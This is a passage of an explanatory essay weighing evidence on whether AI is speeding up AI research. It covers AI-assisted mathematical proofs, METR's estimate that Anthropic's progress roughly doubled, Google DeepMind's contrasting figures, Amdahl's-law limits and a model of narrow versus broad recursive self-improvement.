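People who give these replies grant that AI lacks original insight, but results in mathematics and theoretical computer science have made that harder to defend. The evidence of such insight was thin when Clark reviewed it in May 2026. A team had used a Google system on about 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and obtained 13 solutions, one of which the team considered mildly interesting. Clark also noted that nothing had matched Move 37, a famously surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo, in the ten years since, and took this as a weak sign against machine creativity.

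In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the cheapest way to connect a network, which had been an open problem for decades. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. The Riemann hypothesis was also proved that month with the help of AI. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly (GeekRadar, 2026, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*).

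The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems, which respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey had expected to take AI 27 years, but it took three. Theorem proving is the part of academic research that looks most like pure insight, so researchers misjudged how hard the kind of work they thought safest from automation would be for AI.

These results in mathematics do not carry over directly to machine learning research. Generations of mathematicians had agreed that the Riemann hypothesis mattered, and its statement fixes exactly what would count as an answer. A doctoral student in machine learning has to find a question and decide what would settle it. The Fields medallists raise a separate complaint, that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, which a proof may not supply.

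Results are also harder to check in machine learning than in mathematics. A valid proof stays valid, and a program can often confirm it with little computation and without passing invalid proofs, so a company can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. Suppose instead that an AI proposes 1,000 new training methods, only one of which helps, and that the available experiment wrongly passes one useless method in twenty. About 50 useless methods will pass along with the good one. The researchers must then run larger experiments to separate them, or have the judgement to know which to believe.

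But some machine learning questions do have a fixed target, and agents failed on one of them. Epoch AI's test required agents to find a new post-training method that matched specified gains, and they reached at most 15% of those gains. Expensive and noisy feedback probably explains part of the difference from mathematics. Epoch AI could also only fairly test models older than those that produced the autumn's theorems, because the newer ones had probably seen the answer. Repeating the test with a method no current model has seen would provide better evidence about insight in machine learning than another famous theorem would.

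Anthropic researchers tested models' judgement in everyday research on 129 moments from real working sessions when a person had taken a wrong turn. They showed models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the models' answers with the person's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the person 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The person was easy to beat because the sample consisted of mistakes. At 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence that models are getting better at choosing the next step, though only in pursuing a question that somebody else had picked.

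### What the labs measured

If insight were the bottleneck, AI that does most of the coding should barely change the pace of progress. METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, after a small team spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

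Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. An academic might also like the rival explanation that a new idea caused the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR thinks that factors other than AI assistance played a larger role in late 2025.

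In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company credited an above-trend score by one of its Gemini 4 models to more compute and organisational investment. But in November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

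Different uses of the term "recursive self-improvement" may explain some of this. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the economists behind the study of recursive self-improvement observe that some people use the term whenever better models help make models, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or fully autonomous. Kavukcuoglu could be right in the looser sense even if his company's index keeps rising at the same steady rate.

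Anthropic also measures how much R&D work its AI does with only high-level human supervision. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August 2026. Even if that 26% now took no time and everything else stayed the same, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35. A doubling therefore has to come mostly from AI helping people with the other 74%. If Google DeepMind's remaining 12% of code changes represented 12% of the work, the same calculation would give about 1.14, an effect that a noisy index could easily hide.

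#### From overall progress to researchers' speed

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that a doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Ajeya Cotra works at METR and had no part in the Anthropic assessment. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better methods. If each normally supplies half of the growth and only methods speed up, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute stays fixed, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, and guesses that the figure is now nearer ten because each new improvement is harder to find than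 the last.

By Amdahl's law, researchers can work ten times faster only if at most 10% of their work stays at human speed. That would rule out the 60% picture, at least for Anthropic. But the estimate depends heavily on its inputs. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a doubling requires a labour speed-up of about five, which raises the limit to 20%. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4 instead of 2, Cotra's steps give a labour speed-up of about 3.2 and a limit of 31%.

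Cotra's tenfold figure is close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report with internal models, but people are poor judges of their own gains. In its May survey of AI use, METR (2026) notes that reported speed gains probably overstate the gain in value, partly because people take on extra tasks that were not worth doing before AI made them quick. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

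### Narrow and broad capabilities

The benchmarks behind METR's estimate mostly consist of tasks with clear answers. Cunningham and colleagues have a model for what would follow if AI improved mainly at such tasks. They start with a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Progress feeds itself and accelerates, without more people or compute, when

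*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

The term *a* measures how much a 1% gain in algorithms changes the rate at which researchers find new improvements, *b* how much a 1% gain in AI's capabilities raises that rate, and *c* how much a 1% gain in algorithms raises capabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 1. If *b* is 0.4, *a* + *bc* is 0.9 and growth gradually slows. If *b* is 0.6, the sum is 1.1 and growth speeds up. The academic claim is in effect that *b* will shrink as AI runs out of work that doesn't need a new idea.

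Their rough calibration puts current AI below the threshold. To reach it, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to raise R&D productivity by at least 15%. Since coding agents arrived, each point has raised it by about 9%. They say this figure has been rising and don't rule out that AI will cross the threshold soon.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which produce value in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities speed up further AI improvement, so AI could get better and better at improving AI while its usefulness elsewhere grew at the old pace. They suggest that a narrow acceleration would probably cover work that is easy to verify, including much of mathematics and coding. Such an acceleration could be consistent with METR's doubling, the autumn's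 theorems and the poor papers from open-ended tests.

Judgement about open questions is hard to verify, so it would presumably lag in that scenario. Whether this matters for AI progress depends on whether better algorithms require such judgement, and the model allows either answer. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that process's compute by 90%, the total falls from 100 units to 55, a gain of 1.8 times. Further improvements to that process can never raise the gain above two times. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, as in making finished models run faster, and least in designing new architectures, where checking takes many. Architecture design, which produced the transformer, is also where academics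 look for original ideas.

How large that part is remains an empirical question. Chan, Winter and colleagues see indirect evidence that an intelligence explosion could happen even if some tasks stay hard to automate, as long as AI takes over the others fast enough, but they say that nobody has data on which tasks those will be or how much they would limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues have asked the labs to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces, which would be a much closer measure of insight than the share of code it writes.
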